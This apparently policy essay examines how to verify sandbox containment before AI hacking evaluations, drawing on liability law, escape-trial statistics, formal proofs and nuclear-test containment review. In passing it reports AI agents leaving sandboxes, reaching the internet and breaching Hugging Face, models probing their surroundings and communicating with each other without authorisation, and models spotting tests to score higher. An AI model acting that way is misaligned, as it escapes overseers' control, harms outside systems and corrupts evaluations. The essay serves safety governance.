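### What a victim could claim now

The legal standard for AI developers is very uncertain. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, under which a developer would pay no matter how careful it had been. Victims would have to prove negligence while norms of reasonable care are still forming, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that scholars have proposed claims for defective products and for unjust profits, but finds no established doctrine for failures of autonomous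 agents.

Strict liability would remove the need to guess what a court will consider careful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests borrowing it from Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species pay for harm after an escape. The proposal concerns people who use AI agents, and the paper acknowledges that they may find it hard to know an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only occasionally. A laboratory that turns off a model's filters to measure how well it can hack can less easily claim that it didn't know about the danger.

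Developers are also losing the defence that nobody could have foreseen a breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, after the published incidents, anyone who deploys an agent knows or ought to know that it may exceed its instructions and do irreversible harm. The same reasoning would apply to testers. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that courts accept a company's internal safety reports as evidence of what it could foresee. A victim's lawyers could use OpenAI's alert of 27 June as evidence of this kind.

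Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, write that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could count as reckless under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The relevant provision also requires that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the reduced safeguards, because this record can help them defend against a claim of recklessness. Liability can therefore encourage companies to verify safety before a test, even when no rule requires it.

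In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making AI developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to take reasonable safeguards against hacking abilities they knew or had reason to know about, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill would make clear that developers can be liable, but courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

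The first lawsuits mainly ask courts to change OpenAI's conduct. California sued on 16 November, seeking an order to end the alleged danger to the public and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, probably too little to change how a large developer runs its tests. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

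National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If Florida succeeds, a lawsuit about past harm will lead to a requirement for advance approval. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has also sued over the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not involved in that suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, so the case may reveal little about whether victims can recover their losses.

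### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model compares the cost of a check with the harm it would prevent. The check is worth making when

e × N × p × (1 − r) × H > C

C is the cost of the check, including any research lost to delay. N is the number of runs, p is the breach rate per run, and e is the share of breaches the check prevents. H is the average harm per breach if nobody responds, and r is the share of that harm a response averts.

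Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs and a breach rate of one in 23,500, based on the six breaches in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed. On average, 0.43 breaches would occur. Suppose also, for illustration, that the check prevents nine breaches in ten (e = 0.9) and that a response would avert half the harm from any breach (r = 0.5). The check is then worth up to about 0.19 H to the laboratory, or about $190,000 if a breach would do $1 million of harm without a response.

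| Assumption changed | Most that the check is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 H |
| Check prevents only half of breaches (e = 0.5) | 0.11 H |
| Response averts nine-tenths of the harm (r = 0.9) | 0.04 H |
| Response averts nothing (r = 0) | 0.38 H |
| Three developers share the set-up, with 10,000 runs each | 0.57 H |

A good response to a breach greatly reduces the value of checking beforehand, but there are reasons to doubt that r is high. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents often act too quickly and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape of 20 September within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

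The breach rate varies even more. At AISI, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. With the same e and r, checking that evaluation would have been worth 4.5 H, although H may have been small, because AISI found no real-world harm.

### When one error affects every run

Breaches may be concentrated in a few faulty set-ups. Suppose one evaluation in 50 has a connection left open, and every breach occurs in such an evaluation. Each faulty evaluation would then have about 21 breaches in its 10,000 runs if the average rate were the same. The average value of a check is still 0.19 H if e and r stay the same, but both are likely to change.

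Testing the connection would catch nearly every fault of this kind, so e would be close to 1. The value of r would depend on when somebody noticed the first breach. If the team noticed it and stopped the evaluation before the second, the response would prevent 20 of the 21 breaches. If nobody noticed until the evaluation ended, as in Anthropic's incidents, the response would prevent none.

A good record would also be falsely reassuring. A laboratory that had run 30 such evaluations, each in a separately built environment, would have about a 55 per cent chance of never having had a faulty environment.

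### Harm with no upper limit

The model uses average harm, and a very rare disaster can account for most of it. If 99,999 of every 100,000 breaches each do $100,000 of harm and the remaining one does $100 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, 11 times the harm of an ordinary breach. This raises the value of the check in the example from about $19,000 to about $210,000. A laboratory could not learn this average from experience, because its first few dozen breaches would almost certainly all be ordinary.

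If harm has no upper limit, the average harm may be infinite. The formula would then justify any check, however expensive. It would equally justify banning the test, or running it at once if failing to discover a dangerous ability could also lead to unlimited harm, so testers need another way to decide. They can limit what an agent could reach after a failure, as Raftari proposes, for example by using only simulated machines. A reviewer can also set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and refuse any test that might exceed it. Both safeguards must be in place before the test starts.

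### Harm that nobody can undo

A company can replace a stolen password or rebuild a server, but it cannot undo a death or make someone forget private information. Responding after such harm averts little of it, so r is close to zero, which doubles the value of the check in the example. Money also cannot fully compensate for such harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation is only partial, as after a death or serious injury, relying on negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with rules that apply beforehand.

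When a test could cause permanent harm, testers also have a reason to wait, because they can still run it later with better evidence. Governments have often acted only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that reacting may be too late for AI that surpasses human intelligence, because people may be unable to recover from its actions. The known test breaches of 2026 were much less serious, and the victims could repair most of the damage, so these breaches support the argument only if they are early signs of something worse.

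### Evidence that would change the answer

Supporters of prior approval should become more willing to rely on response if laboratories published the full cost of their breaches and even the highest costs were modest. Unannounced drills in which staff reliably stopped runs before serious harm would also support relying on response, as would evidence that victims promptly learned of breaches and received payment. Insurers could add to this evidence by inspecting sandboxes and then offering high coverage at low premiums.

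People who favor responding after a breach should accept stricter checks if breaches kept going unnoticed for months, or if one did more damage than the laboratory could pay for or anyone could reverse. A long series of minor breaches should not reassure either side much about the worst case, because if only one breach in 100,000 leads to disaster, the series would probably not include one that does.

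## Whether containment can be shown to hold before the test

Requiring evidence of containment before a high-risk test starts is useful only if laboratories can produce that evidence. Nobody can promise that a sandbox has no unknown flaws, so a laboratory would have to show that a breach is very unlikely. It could try to make the sandbox fail, prove mathematically that part of it cannot fail, or write an argument that combines everything it knows.

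### What a series of clean trials shows

Suppose a team lets a model try to leave its sandbox n times and it never succeeds. If the chance of escape is p per attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the team rules out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the escape rate is below that limit.

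After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 per cent. That sounds low, but an evaluation has many runs.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the escape rate | Escapes in 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 70,000 | 1 in 23,500 | 0.04 |

The last row uses the breach rate in the runs that Anthropic first reviewed. If each trial lasted eight hours and the team ran 1,000 at a time, 70,000 trials would take a little over three weeks. A less demanding aim is to be 95 per cent confident that an evaluation of 1,000 runs has less than a one in ten chance of any escape. That would still take about 28,000 clean trials, or 28 times as many runs as the evaluation itself.

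Trials can quickly expose a leaky sandbox, and a few hundred may be enough when an escape would do little harm. But showing that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million per run would take three million trials, which is unrealistic.

### When the trials are easier than the real run

The calculation assumes that every trial is as likely to end in an escape as a real run. A team might prefer to run its trials with an older model, which is cheaper and less dangerous. *Stable systems have stable outputs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model at the frontier of cybersecurity can, by definition, find flaws that the previous generation could not. A particular sandbox may have no flaws that the new model could find, but trials with the old model cannot establish that.

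Trials on easier tasks can be just as misleading. Suppose that agents escape in one run in ten when their task has never been solved, and never escape otherwise. Three hundred trials on solved tasks would produce no escapes, and the team would put the escape rate below 1 per cent. If 22 per cent of the real runs used unsolved tasks, as in ExploitGym, there would be 22 escapes per 1,000 runs on average. Shorter trials have the same weakness, because eight-hour trials cannot reveal escapes that start only after eight hours, however many trials the team runs.

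The instructions matter too, since OpenAI's models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure under the public ChatGPT set-up. If a team ran 300 clean trials with that set-up and then removed it for the evaluation, the limit could rise from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI has warned that they can spot familiar test patterns and adjust their answers to score higher. Tests can also understate how well models behave. In OpenAI's research, models that reasoned more about how they were being graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI considers tests more useful when they reflect the environments and long time spans of actual use.

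Trials also have to account for agents helping each other. At OpenAI, an agent that found a way out could tell hundreds of others. Three hundred isolated trials would show how often one agent escapes alone, but would provide little evidence about whether containment holds when several hundred agents share what they find.

A team can learn more from its trials by making them harder than the evaluation. Testers now try to keep impossible tasks out of evaluations, but these tasks are useful in a trial inside a second sandbox because agents are more likely to look for a way out when they can't solve a task. If 300 trials on unsolved tasks with the longest time limit are clean, the limit of 1 per cent should also hold for easier work. If solved tasks carried almost no risk and made up 78 per cent of the evaluation, the limit for the whole evaluation would be about 0.2 per cent. Establishing that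 limit without the harder trials would take nearly 1,400 trials.

A tested sandbox can still fail in a way nobody tested for. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox its agents left in July.

### What a mathematical proof covers

A proof can cover actions that nobody has tried. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that an agent framework, the software that carries out the actions a model requests, never carries out one that breaks the safety policy. The framework accepts only certain types of action, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof assumes only that the model returns actions of those types, so it holds whichever actions the model chooses, in any order, and however capable or hostile the model is.

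The proof uses a simple version of the framework, in which the policy is easy to check, and a detailed version, which describes how the framework actually operates. Moon and Varshney first prove that no sequence of actions can break the policy in the simple version. They then prove that both versions start in matching states and that every step in the detailed version has a matching step in the simple one, so the two stay matched and the detailed version can't break the policy either. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.

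Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using four types of action. The proof guarantees that an agent can read files only in its assigned folder, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. They have yet to apply the method to larger frameworks with dozens of action types.

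Moon and Varshney rank this guarantee above red teaming (having people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ordinary sandboxing, because the evidence for those methods covers only the cases somebody has tried. A more capable model doesn't weaken the proof. However, the proof assumes what they call *effect exclusivity*, meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world must pass through the framework's list of actions. It doesn't cover any other route out, or flaws in the operating system, the hardware or the sandbox underneath, so they recommend using a sandbox as well.

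This assumption is hard to meet in a hacking test because the agent needs a general command line. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if an agent is allowed to use one, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that command line. The method is better suited to agents with a few narrow tools, such as one that only looks up documents.

A proof can also be correct when the policy it verifies is wrong. AISI had chosen to give its agents open internet access, so a proof that its network followed the plan would not have removed that access. Moon and Varshney found that in one version of their own experiment, a language model left a record empty, so a safety rule about everything in that record was automatically true. In the same way, a rule that a manager must approve every purchase in the accounts is satisfied if nobody enters any purchases. Moon and Varshney's specification passed all three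 of their automatic quality checks, which suggests that a person should still read what has been proved.

Proof may be more useful for a simple barrier around the sandbox. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that checking a safety condition can be much easier than solving the agent's task. For example, a network rule can block the public internet regardless of what the agent is planning. If the outer barrier permits only one connection, to the interface through which the model runs, engineers have much less to prove than they would for a whole agent framework. They would still have to show that the service at the other end cannot pass traffic on, which is where OpenAI's package store failed. Lu also cautions that verification confirms only the conditions checked.

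### An argument for one configuration

A reviewer has to decide whether these pieces of evidence together cover the planned test. In July 2026, Siddik called for a containment argument specific to each configuration. The argument would cover the agent's tools and privileges, the network connections that can leave the sandbox, the threat the containment is meant to withstand, and the likelihood of an escape. The laboratory could measure that likelihood in trials or justify its figure in some other way.

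In the earlier example of a test against a company's network, the argument might include the claims that the agent has a command line but no administrator rights and that the only outside connection leads to the model's interface. It might rest on the assumption that the agent will actively look for a way out for eight hours. Trials without an escape would then support an upper limit on how often the agent escapes the inner sandbox, and a proof or inspection would support the claim that the outer barrier blocks everything except the connection to the model's interface.

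Writing down the argument that containment will hold makes gaps easier to see. Anthropic and Irregular would have had to state that no outside connection existed and give their evidence. It would also be easier to tell when the argument no longer applied, for example because the time limit had increased from eight hours to 24.

Writing a new argument for every test would be slow. Lu wants teams to reuse evidence about shared infrastructure and focus on what differs in the new test, but considers it an open research question which findings they can safely reuse. A proof about an unchanged network barrier might still apply, but results from trials with last year's model probably would not.

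### The chance that the argument is wrong

A careful argument can arrive at a tiny probability of disaster and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

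The first product is the risk calculated in the assessment, multiplied by the probability that the assessment's argument is sound. The second is the risk that remains because the argument may be flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so the full risk is about 1,000 times what the report calculated.

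For a sandbox, the figures might be much worse. Suppose a laboratory calculates a one in a million chance of a serious breach during an evaluation. A reviewer thinks there is a one in 100 chance that the argument has a major flaw, in which case the chance of a breach would be one in ten. The full risk is then about one in 1,000. If the laboratory refines its calculation to one in a billion, the full risk is still about one in 1,000. Halving the chance of a major flaw would halve the risk.

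The correction matters much less when the calculated risk is high. With the same doubts about the argument, a calculated risk of 5 per cent becomes 5.05 per cent. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of the smallest numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. When the calculated figure is that small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

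Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also discuss an influential safety analysis of the RHIC, an American particle collider, which put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year but relied on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the calculated risk.

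A particle collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that the disasters the collider might cause are rare, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. A corrected analysis still found a very low risk, so the gap was harmless, but the experts did not have that analysis when they approved the collider.

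A reviewer can judge that a claimed risk of one in a billion is too confident even if nobody can measure the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. The reviewer only has to think that the chance of a serious mistake is well above one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risk assessment for AI and for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that rough expert estimates are unavoidable when people have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

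### Trinity and Castle Bravo

Physicists faced this problem before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air, which might spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reaction could replace it, so the reaction would die out. They could not test this safely on a smaller scale, and the decision to go ahead relied on the calculation.

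Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report, the year after the test. They found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Their conclusion was right, but Trinity's success was poor evidence of how reliable the reasoning had been. By the formula for clean trials, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

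Castle Bravo, a nuclear test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, went much worse. The designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had also developed the Trinity bomb, predicted an explosive yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculation. They classify Castle Bravo as a model failure. The designers understood the physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, a component of the bomb's fuel that turned out to supply most of the energy. More precise arithmetic would not have corrected this error.

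OpenAI's failure in July was similar. Its engineers understood network isolation, but they treated the package store as a controlled service and did not account for the flaws that made it a way out of the sandbox.

### How to make an argument more reliable

Ord and colleagues argue that although every safety argument may be flawed, this need not rule out all experiments, because a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a one in 100 chance of a major flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, both will fail in only one case in 10,000. A later safety report for the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would decay, that dangerous ones were implausible even if they didn't decay, and that if such black holes were dangerous, they would already have destroyed long-lived stars.

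A laboratory could argue that the agent cannot leave its sandbox and, separately, that it could do no serious harm if it escaped. These arguments are independent only if they do not share a weak point. If both rely on the same network diagram, a connection missing from that diagram could invalidate both.

Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team tries to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it objectively. They suggest using the argument to predict smaller, more frequent events as well, because people can check those predictions against experience. In an AI test, the argument might imply that agents will reach the outer barrier in fewer than one run in 1,000. If monitors record 20 such runs in the first 1,000, the argument is wrong, even though the barrier has held every time, and the team can stop before the mistake leads to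 a breach.

### Why evidence goes out of date

All this evidence describes the sandbox and model at the time of the check, but engineers then update software, open connections for new work and replace machines. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each week that one of these changes opens a gap. After 13 weeks, the chance that the sandbox has stayed closed is about 50 per cent. If a team checks every 13 weeks, and each check finds and closes any gap, the sandbox will be open about 27 per cent of the time on average. Weekly checks reduce this to 2.5 per cent and daily checks to about 0.4 per cent.

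A repair can also be in the code without running on the machines. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide security effort in which more than 250 people looked for weaknesses across over 100 service areas. Follow-up checks found that some of the repairs engineers had added to the code were not running on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI now wants someone to retest each repair independently after it goes live, and to keep the case open if the result is unclear.

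A model can become harder to contain during training, even if its sandbox stays the same. During one of the training runs behind the model that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings more and more often, because training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. Containment that was adequate at the start of training might have become inadequate by the end, and trials with an early version of the model would have missed the change.

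Recent incidents at OpenAI show how briefly a containment check can be relied on. When cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with a repaired package store, agents reached the internet again the next day. On 26 August, the company published plans for stronger isolation, and 25 days later a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet again. An approval given in August would not have revealed the error, whether it was introduced after the last check or missed by it.

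OpenAI now tests its containment continuously, with its strongest models as the attackers. Raftari similarly concludes that testers have to verify the boundary while the agent is operating. Continuous testing greatly shortens the time an ordinary mistake can go unnoticed. It is less reliable when a much stronger model arrives, because the older models may miss weaknesses that the new one can find. The new model then has to attack the sandbox, under the closest supervision, before anyone relies on the earlier results.

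## Underground nuclear tests and high-containment laboratories

Underground nuclear tests and high-containment laboratories are the closest precedents for a required check on AI tests, because in both fields somebody approves the containment itself before the work starts. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion once it has begun, so the people who ran underground tests had to determine beforehand whether the site would contain it. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens have a similar problem, because one unnoticed escape can start an epidemic. AI sandboxes differ in that engineers can retest them every hour and repair any faults they find.

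### How the Baneberry test vented

The United States moved its nuclear tests underground to stop fallout. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions anywhere else, and banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and leaves a cavity full of hot steam. The shock pushes the surrounding rock outwards, and when the rock springs back it locks into a compressed ring around the cavity. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of a 1989 report to Congress, explains that this ring closes cracks and keeps new ones from forming. The rock needs only a little strength for this to work. Crews also fill the shaft above the device with gravel, sand and solid plugs so that gas can't escape through it.

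On 18 December 1970, the fairly small Baneberry test exploded a 10-kiloton device 278 metres below the Nevada desert, according to *Calculational examination of the Baneberry event*. Nothing seemed wrong for about three minutes. Then a crack opened in the ground and a cloud of radioactive dust and gas rose some 3,700 metres. Managers had expected the wind to carry any leak north-east, so they had not cleared a workers' camp to the west. Winds near the ground carried some of the cloud there, and a number of people were exposed to radiation, as the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995) recounts. The State Department's *Venting from AEC Nuclear Test of December 18, 1970 (BANEBERRY)* reports that Canada later told American diplomats it had detected debris from the test.

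A scientist from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, described the technical inquiry to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. The device was in water-saturated clay, where the testers had expected dry sediment. Wet clay transmits shock better, so the explosion affected the ground like a larger one. The water also turned into a large volume of steam, which had a route to the surface through a previously unknown fault. The investigators could not tell whether any one of these conditions would have been enough by itself.

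Nobody knew about the fault, but some people had doubts about the site. Crews had struggled to drill the hole, and the containment group at the Livermore laboratory asked for measurements of the rock's density and the speed of sound in it. Billy Hudson, a member of the group, recalled that they didn't get the measurements because they were worried only that the site was unusual and couldn't say which readings would mean a leak. Hudson said that by the 1990s the burden of proof had reversed, and people who wanted to go ahead with a test had to show that a colleague's fear was groundless.

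Before Baneberry, the laboratories worked to prevent leaks mainly to protect their data, with little concern for outsiders. Radiation blackened the photographic film that recorded the results. Cliff Olsen, also of Livermore, estimated that data loss was about 90 per cent of the reason for working on containment in the 1960s. Managers paid less attention to leaks that did not threaten the film, and the testers recovered their data from Baneberry even though it leaked. This supports the argument that a laboratory left to decide alone will check what protects its results more carefully than what protects other people.

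A good record had also made the testers less careful. Because dozens of earlier shots had performed adequately, the Sandia scientist said, few people saw a reason to spend more time and money on geology.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, stopped them for seven months while it examined its practices. OpenAI's pause in early July 2026 lasted two days.

### What the sponsor had to show

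The Commission already had a review panel, but its members cared more about whether an experiment would succeed than whether it would leak. After Baneberry the Commission reorganised the panel and added experts on rock and groundwater. The new Containment Evaluation Panel first met in March 1971 and reviewed every test from then on, however small.

The sponsor, usually the Livermore or Los Alamos laboratory, presented its plan two to three months before the scheduled test. It had to describe the rock, its water content and any nearby faults, using samples and measurements from the hole. Government geologists checked this description and attended the presentation. The sponsor also had to explain how it would fill the shaft and block the cables, because gas can travel a long way inside a cable.

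Depth depended on the size of the explosion. By the late 1980s the testers used the approximate rule

depth in feet = 400 × ∛(yield in kilotons)

with a minimum of 600 feet. The yield in this formula is the most that the device could credibly produce, which may be much more than its designers expect. An 8-kiloton maximum, for example, requires a depth of 800 feet.

The rule came from a failure. An earlier version used 300 instead of 400, based on a single successful test in 1957. The next year, the testers buried a device at exactly the depth given by that version and it vented, so they added a few hundred feet.

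Even the later rule would probably not have stopped Baneberry. It sets a minimum depth of 862 feet (about 263 metres) for 10 kilotons, and the device was buried 15 metres deeper. The test would have broken the rule only if its greatest credible yield was above about 12 kilotons. Only somebody who examined the clay could have seen that the usual depth was too shallow there, so the panel had to judge each site rather than simply apply a formula.

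In tunnels, which they used for experiments on military equipment, the testers built three containment vessels, one inside another, each meant to hold the explosion even if the other two failed. Before the test, they closed the tunnel, pumped in gas containing a tracer and checked whether any leaked out, though the gas was at far lower pressure than an explosion would produce. This is similar to checking that a sandbox is offline by trying to load a web page from inside it.

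### Who judged the plan and who gave permission

The panel had a chairman, James Carothers of Livermore, and up to 11 members. Six came from Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the US Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute, and the rest were chosen for their expertise. Most of the members therefore belonged to organisations that ran or supported tests, and would not count as fully independent under the definition used here for AI tests.

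Several arrangements made the panel more independent than its membership suggests. Its rules barred it from considering cost, schedule or the purpose of a test. Members gave their own opinions, not their employers'. When two of them got into a shouting match, Carothers removed both, and then told Los Alamos that it had no right to a representative. Rivalry also helped, because Livermore and Los Alamos each had experts who could find weaknesses in the other's plans. AI developers have similar expertise, but to review each other's experiments they would have to show competitors their unreleased models and internal networks.

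Each member put the plan in category A, B or C, or said they were unable to decide. A meant high confidence that the explosion would be contained, B meant less but still adequate confidence, and C meant some doubt. Containment counted as successful if normal instruments detected no radioactivity outside the test site and there was no unexpected release within it.

The panel did not vote and could not forbid a test. Carothers summarised the opinions for the manager of the government's Nevada office, who decided whether to request authority to fire. In practice, a single C was enough to stop a plan. No request ever went forward with a C, although one did in 1984 with a member unable to decide. One member gave a Los Alamos test a C because he did not understand a new way of studying the site. The laboratory's staff travelled to Denver to explain it, and he changed his opinion.

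According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, another chapter of the 1989 report, the request then went to the Energy Department's Office of Military Application for approval. It included every panel member's opinion, a safety study and an environmental review. Preparations continued in the meantime, but nobody took an irreversible step before the office approved the request. AI developers could do the same by building the sandbox and writing the tasks while a reviewer studies the plan.

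An official called the Test Controller then made the final decision on whether and when to fire. The day before the test, the laboratory had to show that crews had carried out the plan in the field. Temperature readings from inside the plugs, for instance, showed whether the plugs had hardened. On the morning of the test, forecasters worked out where the wind would carry a leak, and monitoring teams positioned themselves accordingly. The Test Controller could still postpone the test at that point.

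### The record after Baneberry

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) compared releases before and after the reform. Thirty underground tests up to and including Baneberry had released about 25.3 million curies of radioactivity. From 1971 to 1988, all releases totaled about 54,000 curies, nearly 470 times less. A person standing at the worst point on the site's boundary for every test after Baneberry would have received as much extra radiation as people get from natural sources in 32 minutes.

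The panel was not responsible for all of this improvement. Three tests in 1962, before the treaty, released 14.8 million of the earlier curies, so containment had already improved a good deal by 1970. Carothers also thought that field crews had prevented most of the small leaks by sealing cables properly, work the panel never saw. Still, no test after Baneberry vented as it did, and the largest later containment failure released about a thousandth as much.

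By its own definition, the panel failed to predict a leak four times in more than 200 tests.

| Test | Opinions beforehand | Release in curies | Detected outside the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camphor, 1971 | Six in the top category | 360, of which testers let out 140 on purpose | No |
| Diagonal Line, 1971 | All A except one B | 6,800 | Yes |
| Riola, 1980 | Eight A | 3,100 | Yes |
| Agrini, 1984 | Seven A, two B | 690 | No |

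The failure rate under "high confidence" was therefore slightly under 2 per cent. At about a dozen tests a year, that is a respectable record of one small leak every four or five years. At the same rate per run, an evaluation of 1,000 AI runs would have nearly 20 breaches.

The panel's opinions also did little to identify the tests that would leak. The panel did not approve Riola's first location, then unanimously gave an A to the second, where the test leaked. For Diagonal Line, the members predicted that gas would probably seep out after some hours or days, but they thought nobody would detect it outside the site. Officials allowed the test because they judged its purpose worth the risk. The panel could not weigh that purpose, so the people who wanted the results had to take responsibility for the trade-off.

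The panel defined failure narrowly enough to exclude some serious events. In the Mighty Oak test of 1986, hot gas broke through two of the three vessels in the tunnel and destroyed equipment worth $32 million, but the third vessel held. Over the following weeks, the testers ventilated the tunnel and released 36,000 curies, two-thirds of the total for the period. The panel did not count this as a failure because the release was deliberate.

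The 1984 underground nuclear test Midas Myth kept all its radioactivity in the innermost vessel, but three hours later the ground above it collapsed and injured several people, one of whom later died of complications. All nine panel members had given the test an A. Nobody had calculated the chance of a collapse because no tunnel test had ever caused one, though earlier tests elsewhere on the site at the same yield and depth had sometimes caused collapses. A test of AISI's network would similarly have missed the danger there.

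### Doubts about the panel

The Office of Technology Assessment found no further improvement to recommend, but pointed out that nobody had defined "adequate" confidence. It could have meant a one-in-100 chance of failure or a one-in-a-million chance. Choosing a number would have required deciding how much risk the tests were worth, and opponents of nuclear weapons would have chosen differently from supporters. Outsiders had not volunteered for the risk. The report also criticised the government for secrecy because it did not announce every test, even when some radioactive material reached the air.

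According to the report, the testers learned most of what they knew about dangerous rock from experience, often from tests that went wrong. The panel's demanding advance checks therefore relied largely on lessons from past errors. A new field can't have the same confidence in its checks without a similar record, but AI laboratories could build one sooner by sharing information about their breaches and near misses.

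People inside the programme had sharper criticisms, many of which Carothers collected for the Defense Nuclear Agency. Joe Hearst, a Livermore scientist, sat in on meetings where colleagues rehearsed their presentations and decided to leave out details that might lead to questions. The panel accepted the laboratories' figures for the maximum yield and assumed that any mistakes would be honest ones. John Rambo, also at Livermore, said that sessions had come to resemble a train running past a station. Sometimes his calculations for a test gave alarming results although the ordinary measurements looked normal, and the review went through without difficulty.

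Tom Scolman, a former test director at Los Alamos, had long believed that someone could present Baneberry again and get it approved, though by the time of the interview he thought this extremely unlikely. Robert Brownlee, a panel member, worried about what would happen when the people who remembered the early failures retired. He had asked himself whether he could design a test that was much more likely to fail and still get straight A's. He thought the older members would catch him, but that getting such a test approved would be far easier in five years.

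These are reasons to test the reviewers as well as the containment, as Raftari proposes for AI. But the same people mostly wanted to keep the panel. Hudson thought that designers paid attention to detail because they expected to face clever critics in public, and this would have helped even if the panel had never rejected anything. The panel did sometimes send a laboratory to another site. Testers found about one drill hole in 25 unsuitable for the planned test, but they could usually keep it for a smaller one.

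### How laboratories verify their containment

Biological laboratories resemble AI sandboxes more closely than nuclear test shafts do, because they reuse the same containment for years, while a single explosion destroys a shaft. American practice divides laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which often kill and for which there may be no treatment. The precautions also depend on the procedure, and can be stricter for work that grows a large volume of a microbe or creates a fine spray.

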